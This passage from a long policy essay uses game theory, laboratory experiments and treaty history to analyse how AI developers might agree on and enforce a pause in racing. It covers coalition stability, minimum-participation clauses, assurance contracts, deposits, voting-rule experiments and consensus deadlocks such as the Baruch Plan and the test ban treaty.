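The calculation assumes that B responds to cheating by racing forever, a threat as hard to believe as the one to end all cooperation in the voting model. But if B discovers cheating within three months, it can deter A by threatening to race for only five months and then return to restraint.

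*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends this reasoning to a race that could end in disaster for everyone. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms avoid this risk if they start level with safety research and also advance at speed *g*. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

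The outcome depends on the hazard rate, or how quickly disaster is likely to strike firms that race. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), joint pacing can't last, because either firm gains by racing, whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm whose rival always races would still gain by slowing down for a while. Between these cutoffs, pacing and racing are both stable. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is the same at every level above the safety threshold, faster safety research lowers both cutoffs.

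In the middle range, firms keep pacing only if each would detect the other's racing soon enough. When the hazard is constant, the limit on how long detection can take has the same form as the inequality above, with the risk of disaster included in the payoffs and the discount factor. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by reporting progress on a company's unreleased models.

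Their model assumes that both firms agree about the hazard. Suppose A thinks it is 0.75 and B thinks it is 0.3. B will then race even if it is certain that A will pace. Better monitoring won't change B's decision, but evidence about the danger might.

Researchers also disagree about how much the winner of a race would gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner's advantage is large enough, rivals will race however bad the possible catastrophe is. One reason to think so is that stopping alone doesn't protect one rival from a disaster that another causes. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) had already argued that racers may overestimate the prize and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on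 superintelligence. These disagreements are mostly about the payoffs, which modelers assume and nobody has measured.

### Coalitions that hold without enforcement

With more than two developers, some can stay out of an agreement and still benefit from the others' restraint. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce and finds that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

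Suppose a developer loses 2.5 by pausing, but each pause reduces the risk, which gives every developer 1, including the one that paused. If nobody pauses, everyone gets 0.

| Developers that pause | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| One | −1.5 | 1 |
| Two | −0.5 | 2 |
| Three | 0.5 | 3 |
| Four | 1.5 | 4 |
| Five | 2.5 | – |

A coalition of three, say A, B and C, is stable. If C leaves, A and B would lose by continuing to pause, so they stop, and C gets 0 instead of 0.5. D stays out because joining would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1.5. A coalition of four is unstable because if one member left, the other three would keep pausing, and the one that left would get 3 instead of 1.5.

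The three-member coalition produces a total gain of 7.5, or 60% of the 12.5 possible if all five joined. With a hundred developers and the same costs, the stable coalition would still have three members and would achieve only 3% of the possible gain. Even among five, each developer would rather be one of the two outside, so they may argue for a long time about who has to pause.

The example assumes that each additional pause reduces the risk by the same amount, which may be roughly true of slower training. But some limits are useless if even one party ignores them. If four developers withhold a dangerous model and the fifth publishes an equally dangerous one with open weights, the four achieve little. Under such a limit, nobody can benefit from staying out, and each developer has a reason to join if it expects the others to.

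### When the agreement needs every signature

A minimum-participation clause brings an agreement into force only when enough parties have joined. If the clause requires all five, any one of them can block the agreement. E gets 2.5 if it signs and 0 if its refusal really ends the agreement.

If E refuses anyway, the clause means there is no agreement. But A, B, C and D would each gain 1.5 by going ahead without E, and E would then get 4. If E expects them to do that, it has good reason to refuse. The threat to abandon the agreement is weak because A, B, C and D would hurt themselves by carrying it out.

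The clause would be more credible if the four stood to lose by pausing without E. If a pause cost 4.5 instead of 2.5, the four would lose 0.5 each by pausing without E, so they would abandon the pause. If all five paused, each would still gain 0.5. A very demanding pause can therefore make the clause credible, but it leaves little gain for anyone.

The four could also deposit money that they forfeit if they pause without E. A deposit of 2 each would turn their gain of 1.5 from doing so into a loss of 0.5. The forfeited money should not go to E, because that would give E even more reason to refuse. Whoever holds the deposits must be able to reject a joint request to return them, because all four depositors would want to cancel the arrangement if E refused.

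Reputation might also make a threat to walk away credible. Developers that expect to negotiate many agreements may walk away from this one so that others believe their future threats. Each would give up 1.5 now, so the later agreements must be worth more than that to them. A government could help by passing a law under which its companies' duty to pause lapses unless the rival state's companies join. Pausing without them would then require either a new law or a voluntary decision by the companies.

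Experience with climate treaties is discouraging. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require something substantial of them, and that meeting only one or two of these conditions is easy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed a substantial number of ratifications to enter into force, but in his view this requirement did little to change countries' behaviour. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by land and forests before they would ratify, so the treaty gained members but required less of them. A party whose signature becomes decisive can demand concessions, and these may weaken the agreement that the ratification requirement was supposed to protect.

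### Matching promises, and promises that wait for each other

A matching promise is an offer to do more if others do more. Barrett recounts that Europe has repeatedly made such offers on climate. In 1992, the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on the condition that other industrialised countries adopt it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, but the final agreement required Europe to cut them by only 8%.

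The pausing example suggests one reason why such offers fail. If A promises to pause when B does, B still refuses, because two developers that pause together lose 0.5 each. B gains only if its pause leads at least two others to pause. The same reasoning applies if pauses vary in length. Suppose the costs and benefits in the table are for one month. An extra month costs B 2.5 and brings it a benefit of only 1, but if each of the other four adds 0.4 of a month in response, B's benefit rises to 2.6, slightly more than its cost. Each of the four bears a cost of 1 for its share and also gets 2.6.

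Promises to pause can also depend on each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. But if A promises to pause after B has paused, and B promises to pause after A has, both can keep their promises forever without pausing.

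*Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, even in cases where it could not happen if each firm saw the other's actions immediately.

Faster detection doesn't always help. Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh found that when trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make an early joint stop harder, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only if detection gets faster still.

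One remedy is for each developer to make its promise depend on the other's promise instead of the other's action. A and B could each sign a commitment to pause on 1 March, provided that the other has signed the same commitment by the end of February. A third party could hold both documents and announce whether both have been signed. Neither developer then has to go first. Each still needs a reason to comply on 1 March, so the detection condition still applies.

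With more parties, their conditions may differ. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig has studied binding commitments in which each party states how much it will contribute for each level of contribution by the others. The mechanism then selects the largest contributions consistent with all the statements. Suppose A, B and C each commit to pausing if at least two others pause, D if at least three others do, and E only if all four others do. We can find the outcome by assuming that all five pause, then removing any party whose condition is not met. Every condition is met, so all five pause. If E refuses to take part, D still has three others, so the remaining four pause. If D had also required four others, E's refusal would make D drop out too, and only A, B and C would pause.

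The procedure avoids the waiting problem because it starts by assuming that everyone pauses. If it started by assuming that nobody pauses, no condition would be met and nobody would begin. However, it doesn't solve free-riding. With these commitments and the payoffs in the table, E does better by refusing, because the other four pause anyway. For E's choice to determine whether the others pause, each of the four would have to commit to pausing only if all five do, and they would have to be unable to make a new agreement after E refused.

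### Assurance contracts and refunds

In an assurance contract, pledges bind only if enough people make them. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to prevent a flood. A resident who works on the dike loses 100 if the others leave it unfinished. If everyone works, each resident gets 900, but someone who stays home while the others finish the dike gets 950.

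The mayor first announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up. Nobody now risks wasted effort, but each would still rather stay at home and get 950. The mayor then announces that work will begin only if everyone turns up. Anyone who stays at home now gets nothing, so it is stable for everyone to work. But it is also stable for nobody to turn up, because anyone who expects the others to stay at home has no reason to come.

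Tabarrok removed this second outcome by adding a payment. The organiser pays everyone who accepted if too few people accept. Suppose that a foundation offers the five developers a contract to pause if all of them accept, and promises 0.5 to each one that accepted if any of them refuses. D's payoffs would be:

| | The other four all accept | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **D accepts** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
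| **D refuses** | 0 | 0 |

D does better by accepting, no matter what it expects the others to do. If all five reason this way, they all accept, and the foundation never has to pay.

The refund addresses distrust but not free-riding. If D refuses when the others accept, it gets 0 only if the contract's failure stops the other four from pausing. If they would pause anyway, D gets 4. The contract therefore requires a credible threat that the other four won't pause without D, as an all-five clause does.

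It also requires the organiser to know what the developers want. If E prefers to race, it will refuse, and the foundation will owe the others a total of 2. In one of Tabarrok's examples, with a large group whose private valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a profit-maximising organiser succeeds only about half the time. According to the forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, such contracts are unlikely to raise much money in practice, because it is hard to find many people who value a good above a known minimum. An AI halt involves far fewer parties, but they have good reasons to hide how much they would pay for it or how much they would need to be paid to join.

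### Payments, deposits and penalties

Suppose A, B, C and D are pausing and E is still racing. If E joined, it would lose 1.5, but each of the others would gain 1. If they each paid E 0.5, all five would be better off. E would end up with 4.5 and each of the others with 2. But D might then notice that E did better by refusing, and refuse next time. Payments are safer when they depend on something that a party can't easily imitate, such as being far behind when the talks begin.

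A country can reward a rival for restraint with technology instead of money. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. If the leader shares its discoveries gradually, it can stop when the other country cheats, whereas it couldn't take back discoveries it had shared all at once. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is within a middle range.

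Developers could also promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits, which is called a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines this idea with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If A would receive part of B's winnings, A minds losing to B less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. In the earlier table, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 among five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%. But the fall in enmity is an assumption of the model, and a developer that doesn't trust its rivals to share would behave as before.

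Deposits can make up for slow detection. In the monthly example, restraint fails if cheating takes eight months to discover. It holds again if each developer posts a deposit worth about 13, or roughly two months of the payoff from restraint, and forfeits it for cheating. If discovery takes a year, the deposit has to be about 62, or more than ten months of that payoff. Deposits are therefore a reasonable way to supplement verification that is slightly too slow, but using them in place of verification is expensive. Someone also has to rule that a breach has occurred, and the developers must be unable to block that ruling.

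A penalty on outsiders makes refusing to join less attractive. In the coalition example, any penalty above 1.5 would make E prefer to join. The threat again has to be credible. If imposing the penalty lowers each of the four members' payoffs by 0.3, and each gains 1 if E gives in, they should impose it only if they think E is more than 30% likely to give in.

Barrett describes a trade threat that worked. In 2002, the United States imposed tariffs on steel imports, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. The threat was credible because the EU had its own reasons to carry it out, and neither side considered leaving the WTO,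 whose benefits both valued.

Barrett was less confident that trade penalties could force countries into a climate treaty, because strong penalties may be neither credible nor legitimate. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did restrict trade with non-members, but it covered a much narrower problem. Members of an AI halt could ban models trained in breach of it from their markets. The ban would stop outsiders from using those models to take members' domestic customers during the pause, but it would not stop the training or protect members' markets in other countries.

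Penalties also lose force as threats once they are permanent. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it can't threaten to impose those restrictions on a Chinese developer that refuses to join an agreement. It could offer to relax them if the developer joined, but the extra chips would help the developer catch up if it later broke the agreement.

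## Laboratory experiments on voting rules and conditional contributions

Game theory predicts how developers would behave if they had certain preferences and reasoned well. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave that way. Researchers set the payoffs, place some groups under one rule and some under another, and pay the participants, usually students, according to the result. Because only the rule differs between the groups, a difference in behaviour probably comes from it.

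### Voting on private evidence

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey asked students in groups of three or six to judge which of two jars was in front of them. One jar stood for a guilty defendant. Each student privately saw one ball, whose colour matched the correct jar 70% of the time. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed a unanimous vote, and some groups took a straw poll first.

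When a guilty verdict required a unanimous vote and there was no straw poll, students who drew a ball suggesting innocence still voted guilty about 36% of the time in groups of three and about 48% in groups of six. The theory of strategic voting predicts 31% and 65%.

If everyone whose ball suggests guilt votes guilty, a group of six that follows the theory convicts 19% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. At the observed rate, it convicts 7% of the innocent and acquits 64% of the guilty. So if developers behaved like these students, requiring a unanimous vote to start a halt would lead to fewer needless halts and more missed dangers than the theory predicts.

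Discussion before a vote makes the voting rule less important. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups of nine, some with shared interests and some with conflicting ones. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different results, much as theory predicts. When members could exchange messages first, most of the difference disappeared and decisions improved under every rule.

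These students lost nothing by talking and had no secrets to protect, but a developer that shares its test results reveals its progress to rivals. Discussion also takes time, and a group in a hurry may stop talking once it has enough votes, in which case the voting rule would matter again.

*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested a rule that lets each voter consent, dissent or veto. Participants could not talk, and all earned money if the group chose correctly. When evidence for and against a proposal was equally reliable, groups using this rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity. They made fewer mistakes because they accepted good proposals that groups under unanimity rejected. If developers were voting on whether to halt, rejecting a good proposal would mean failing to act on a danger.

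The two rules did about equally well when one piece of negative evidence was strong enough to outweigh positive evidence from everyone else. Whether a warning is that strong depends partly on the number of voters. In the earlier example with five developers, each raises an alarm about a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and about a safe one with probability 0.05, so an alarm is 12 times as likely if the model is dangerous. Silence from one developer is about 2.4 times as likely if the model is safe, silence from two is about 5.6 times as likely, and silence from four is about 32 times as likely. One alarm therefore outweighs silence from two other developers but not from four.

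Suppose danger and safety are equally likely beforehand and the developers are deciding whether to resume training. With three developers, one alarm outweighs the lack of alarms from the other two, so requiring unanimity to resume does not reduce accuracy. With five, one alarm does not outweigh the lack of alarms from the other four, and the rule with three options is better than unanimity. The two rules are again equally good if the developers think resuming too early is more than about 2.7 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily.

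### Bargaining over shares

Developers that agree on the need for a halt may still argue over who gives up what. Miller and Vanberg (2013) studied this kind of dispute in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. They put 48 Oxford students in groups of three and gave each group £20 to divide. The group voted on a randomly chosen member's proposal, and if it failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. A proposal needed two votes to pass for half the students and all three for the other half. The students played 15 times, in new groups each time.

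| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed in the first round | 87% | 70% |
| Responders who rejected a share at the level theory predicts (about 30%) | 48% | 64% |
| Responders who rejected a smaller share | 92% | 100% |
| Usual offer to the member with the smallest share | Nothing | About 30% |

Unanimity would produce more failures even if each person were equally willing to accept an offer under either rule, because it requires more votes. But the students were also less willing to accept a poor offer under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that people who reject an offer under majority rule risk getting nothing next time, because the next proposer can leave them out, which is impossible under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg found no difference between the rules for offers above 31%, which about 90% of responders accepted.

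The earlier estimate of a 59% chance that five developers agree unanimously may therefore be too high.

Students gained little by holding out under unanimity. In the 22 cases where a student rejected a proposal that then came up for decision, the rejected offer averaged 28% of the sum, and the next offer averaged 32% of a smaller sum. On those averages, the student who refused gained 16 pence, while the other two together lost £2.16.

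If proposals kept failing at the same rate in later rounds, delay would waste about 4% of the money under unanimity and about 1.5% under majority rule. The extra loss is small for a rule that protects everyone from exclusion, but that judgment depends on how much harm each failure does. If a month of failed talks allowed the irreversible release of an AI system, the same difference in failure rates would be much more serious.

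People may also be more patient when they lose little by waiting. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Fréchette and colleagues in which groups of three rejected more first proposals when a rejection left the sum unchanged than when it halved the sum. A developer that keeps training during the talks may lose little from delay or even gain from it. An interim halt would make delay harmful to that developer, but the developer would first have to accept the halt.

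*Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes an experiment in which each second of discussion made it more likely that the game would stop before anyone could make a proposal. If that happened, the players received fixed amounts that added up to less than they could have shared. Groups still talked for longer under unanimity than under majority rule. AI negotiations carry a similar risk, because a developer might win the race or cause an accident while the others are still discussing terms.

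In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, so these groups took longer to agree. Unanimity caused more delay in small and large groups alike, but the extra delay was no greater in the larger groups. This is evidence against Buchanan and Tullock's view that unanimity makes agreement especially hard to reach as a group grows, though the laboratory groups were much smaller than a treaty body.

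Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) gave only one player in each group of three the power to block a majority. Miller and Vanberg report that this player got a larger share, whether or not they made the proposal, and that agreement took longer. If one developer had a veto because of its computing power, the others should expect it to use the veto to get better terms as well as to protect itself.

### Reaching a threshold together

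Some dangers arise only if a group does too little in total. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 180 students received €40 each and played in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, everyone risked losing it.

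A fair share was €20, which left a student with €20 if the group succeeded. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed kept the €40 only if the disaster didn't happen. With ten groups at each level of risk, the results were:

| Chance of disaster if the group failed | Expected money after paying nothing in a failed group | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
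| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 90%, members of successful groups did five times as well as members of groups that paid nothing, and everyone knew this. Half the groups still failed, after paying in most of what they needed. At 50%, paying a fair share did not improve a member's average outcome, so it isn't surprising that most groups failed. Convincing developers that the danger is real may therefore be necessary for a halt but not sufficient.

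The students in that experiment started with equal amounts of money. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues made some members of each group richer than others. Unequal groups succeeded less often, but non-binding pledges helped considerably. Groups tended to succeed when their richer members showed early on that they would pay more. This suggests that a leading AI developer could make agreement on a halt more likely by making a larger sacrifice first, although a leader that fears losing its position may be the least willing to do so.

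In both experiments, everyone knew how much the group had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players don't know the required amount. Each player in a group of ten had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. For every chip contributed, each player received €0.05. If the group contributed too few, every player lost €15. The players could propose a target and announce pledges before contributing, but neither was binding.

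When players knew that their group had to contribute 150 chips to avoid a loss, most groups avoided it. When they knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, contributions fell sharply and the loss became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect.

The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players have contributed a total of 135, the tenth can reach it by contributing 15, which costs €6 and avoids a loss of €15. As in the assurance game, each player wants to contribute if everyone expects the others to do their part.

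If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the risk by only one percentage point. The lower risk is worth €0.15 to the contributor, who also receives the usual €0.05, but a valuable chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from each chip. The uncertainty therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group should contribute as much as possible but each member prefers to keep its own valuable chips.

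Better knowledge of the threshold helps only if it is precise enough. With these payoffs, contributing a valuable chip is worthwhile only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Reducing the range from 100 chips to 50 therefore makes no difference, while reducing it from 20 to 10 does. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found a similar dividing line. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrower than this and almost never when it was wider.

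This is a serious problem for an AI halt, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developer loses control of it. A developer can argue that one more training run probably won't cross that threshold. An agreement can set a precise limit, such as an amount of computing power or a test result, but the limit doesn't create the danger that motivated the students. A developer that exceeds it may suffer no harm unless the other parties impose a penalty, so the limit has to be enforced.

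### Sanctions, common commitments and conditional offers

People will sometimes set up that enforcement themselves. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put participants in groups of four and gave each 20 tokens to keep or contribute. In one version, every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. Before contributing, players could join an organisation that would force its members to contribute everything. It took effect only if everyone who joined voted for it, and players who stayed out could still keep their tokens.

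If all four join, each gets 32 tokens, before a small set-up cost. If only three join, each of them gets 24 and the outsider gets 44. If the organisation fails and nobody contributes, everyone has 20. Three selfish members should therefore go ahead without the fourth. But many participants voted against an organisation that left someone outside, and the organisations that went into operation usually included everyone.

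This threat seemed weak in the example of five developers, because A to D would hurt themselves by abandoning the pause if E refused. But the participants were willing to give up money rather than let an outsider profit from their restraint. If E expects A to D to feel the same way, E has good reason to join. However, the same attitude can destroy a useful agreement among four developers when the fifth never intended to sign. A chief executive with a duty to shareholders might also be less willing than a student to pay for fairness.

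What the parties negotiate about may also affect how much they cooperate. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had participants negotiate contributions to a project that benefited all of them. Participants differed in the benefits and costs of cooperating, and anyone could stay out. Some groups negotiated a single commitment that applied equally to everyone. In other groups, each member made an individual commitment, and in the rest, the group negotiated a package tailored to each member. The single commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not agreements were enforceable, and enforcement increased cooperation most under the single commitment.

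The earlier pausing example suggests why. If A alone promises an extra month, it loses 1.5. But if the shortest pause anyone proposes applies to all five, A can propose an extra month without risk of pausing alone, and each gains 2.5 if the others propose it too. E can shorten its own pause only by shortening everyone else's, which it would regret.

A single commitment works less well if the parties want very different things. If one party wants a 12-month halt and another wants 2 months, applying the shortest proposal to everyone gives a 2-month halt. Schmidt and Ockenfels's participants had unequal costs and benefits, so a uniform rule can work despite some inequality, but none of the participants preferred the project to fail.

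Parties can also make their contributions conditional without agreeing on a common amount. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018), Reischmann and Oechssler let each participant offer to contribute if at least a certain number of people did so in total. The largest group whose conditions were all met then contributed. Over repeated rounds, participants contributed considerably more than when they simply chose whether to contribute.

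This supports the idea that developers could submit conditional promises at the same time, so that none has to go first. Participants could also change their conditions from round to round, which let them respond to someone who required too many or too few others to contribute. Developers would have the same chance under a series of short renewable halts, but not under a single vote on whether to halt. In the laboratory, the computer collected contributions as soon as the conditions were met, whereas a developer could keep training even after its conditions were met.

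### Language-model agents and tabletop exercises

Researchers can now run similar games with AI systems in place of students. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), groups of language-model agents shared a fishery and other common resources, which collapsed if the agents took too much. The agents could talk between rounds. All but the most capable models failed to preserve the resource, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication mattered a great deal, and the agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

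In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a repeated contribution game in which they could choose between groups with and without sanctions. Several ordinary models cooperated at high rates, while models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed little.

Both experiments used models that several newer generations have since replaced, so their success rates are a poor guide to how current systems would perform. AI agents also have no money of their own at stake, may have read about the same games in training, and can behave differently if researchers reword the instructions, so such experiments are weak evidence about what executives or diplomats would do. The experiments can help designers find loopholes in a proposed procedure cheaply before testing it on people. They would be more relevant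 if developers let AI agents negotiate for them.

Tabletop exercises are closer to the real situation than laboratory experiments are. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run AI companies and governments over several simulated years. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises repeatedly changed the course of the race.

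These sessions show what kinds of problems an agreement might face, but they can't establish how likely each problem is or which rule would prevent it. The facilitators drew their conclusions from experience and did not randomly assign groups to different rules. The game's designers also decided how dangerous racing would be and how quickly AI would advance, so players who learned that races are dangerous were partly learning the designers' assumptions.

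### From students to firms and states

Laboratory evidence is strongest on the direction of an effect. In experiments that changed little else, a unanimity rule made Oxford students reject more offers, and an uncertain threshold stopped groups from cooperating. It would be strange if a veto made firms more accommodating instead, for reasons that never affect individuals. But the experiments don't show how large the effects would be among AI developers, and some of the measurements are uncertain even for students.

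In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, five of ten groups succeeded when the risk was 90%, and one of ten when it was 50%. If the risk made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. The gap between the 90% and 10% risks is stronger evidence of an effect, because the corresponding probability is about 3%. Miller and Vanberg reported a probability of about 4% for their difference in first-round agreement, but warned that their test may overstate the reliability of this result because it treats repeated votes as independent.

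The small stakes are an obvious weakness. Miller and Vanberg's students earned an average of about £10, and someone might reject an unfair offer on principle when doing so costs them £6 but not when it costs £6 billion. Experience could also make professional negotiators behave differently from students. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) tested 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience. In a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal, the leaders were more likely than students to reject low offers. So experience doesn't necessarily make people easier to bargain with, although these leaders were playing for themselves and for modest sums.

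Firms and states also differ from students in ways that larger payments wouldn't fix. A chief executive answers to a board and investors, and a negotiator may need approval from a legislature, so either may reject terms they would personally accept. Developers face the same few rivals for years, while many experiments shuffle the groups after each round. Repeated contact gives developers more reason to protect their reputations, but it also gives them time to build grudges.

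The students could usually take the payoffs as given, whereas developers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In most of these games, players also gained nothing directly from another player's loss, but a developer may gain customers when a rival pauses, and a state may value its lead over an adversary for its own sake. The laboratory cooperation rates are therefore probably too high to expect for a limit on the pace of AI development, and more plausible for a testing standard that leaves everyone's relative position unchanged.

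Laboratory experiments also remove most of the difficulty of compliance. The software applied the result when a vote passed and collected the contribution when a player joined the sanctioning organisation. Players could not dispute the count, leave halfway through or conceal a breach, as a developer might by hiding a training run. Experiments without binding agreements, such as the one on uncertain thresholds, are closer to the situation developers face, but even in those everyone eventually learned exactly how much the group had contributed.

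## How treaty bodies that decide by consensus became deadlocked, and what ended the deadlock

Governments have negotiated under consensus rules for decades, with far more at stake than students in a laboratory. Their record shows how negotiators respond when one party blocks the rest for years, and the drawbacks of bypassing that party.

The famous cases are not a representative sample, though, because diplomats and historians write much more about deadlocks that somebody broke or that ended in a dramatic collapse than about those that continue. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where 65 states negotiate by consensus, has produced no treaty since 1996. Bodies that reach consensus without trouble also get little attention. So these cases can show that a method is possible and what its downsides were, but not how often it works.

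### A veto over punishment: the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would manage or inspect all dangerous atomic work. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto a penalty, even one against itself, and the US representative, Bernard Baruch, wanted to remove that right for atomic energy. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, according to *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately thought this unrealistic.

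*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about who should move first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would reduce its arsenal only in stages, after each step of international control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

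Dropping the clause on punishment might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they preferred to build a bomb whatever the terms, this was a deadlock in the game-theoretic sense, and no voting rule could have produced an agreement. Punishing a great power by force would also have meant war, with or without a veto.

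An AI agreement could respond to violations without requiring anyone to vote for a penalty. If an evaluator finds that developer E has broken a halt, that finding could release the other developers from their own promises, and E would lose the benefit of their restraint.

### Taking the treaty to another forum

In 1994 governments began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. In August 1996 India blocked the conference from adopting the text or forwarding it to the UN in New York. India objected that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament and could not take effect unless India ratified it. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

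India could no longer block the text of the test ban treaty, but it could still keep the treaty from coming into force. That requires ratification by 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors. Some nuclear powers had insisted on the list because they saw little point in a ban that left out India, Israel and Pakistan, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China, and the treaty is still not in force.

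The treaty may still have had some effect. Its monitoring stations are running, and North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2023. But other states might have refrained from testing without it.

Supporters of a ban on landmines got a treaty by negotiating outside the body that required consensus. A review conference on conventional weapons, which worked by consensus, ended in May 1996 without a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate one separately. At the final talks in Oslo in 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It needed ratification by any 40 states to take effect, which it did in March 1999.

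The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the landmine ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. The ban is still useful without these countries, since each minefield that a member clears makes somebody safer. An agreement to slow AI training would likewise be useful without every country, but a single outsider can defeat an agreement to withhold a dangerous model.

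### Overruling an objector

The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on rules for voting, so they decide by consensus. Dialogue Earth's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* traces this to 1991, when petrochemical-rich countries forced the proposed voting rules into brackets, which mark text as disputed and are still in place.

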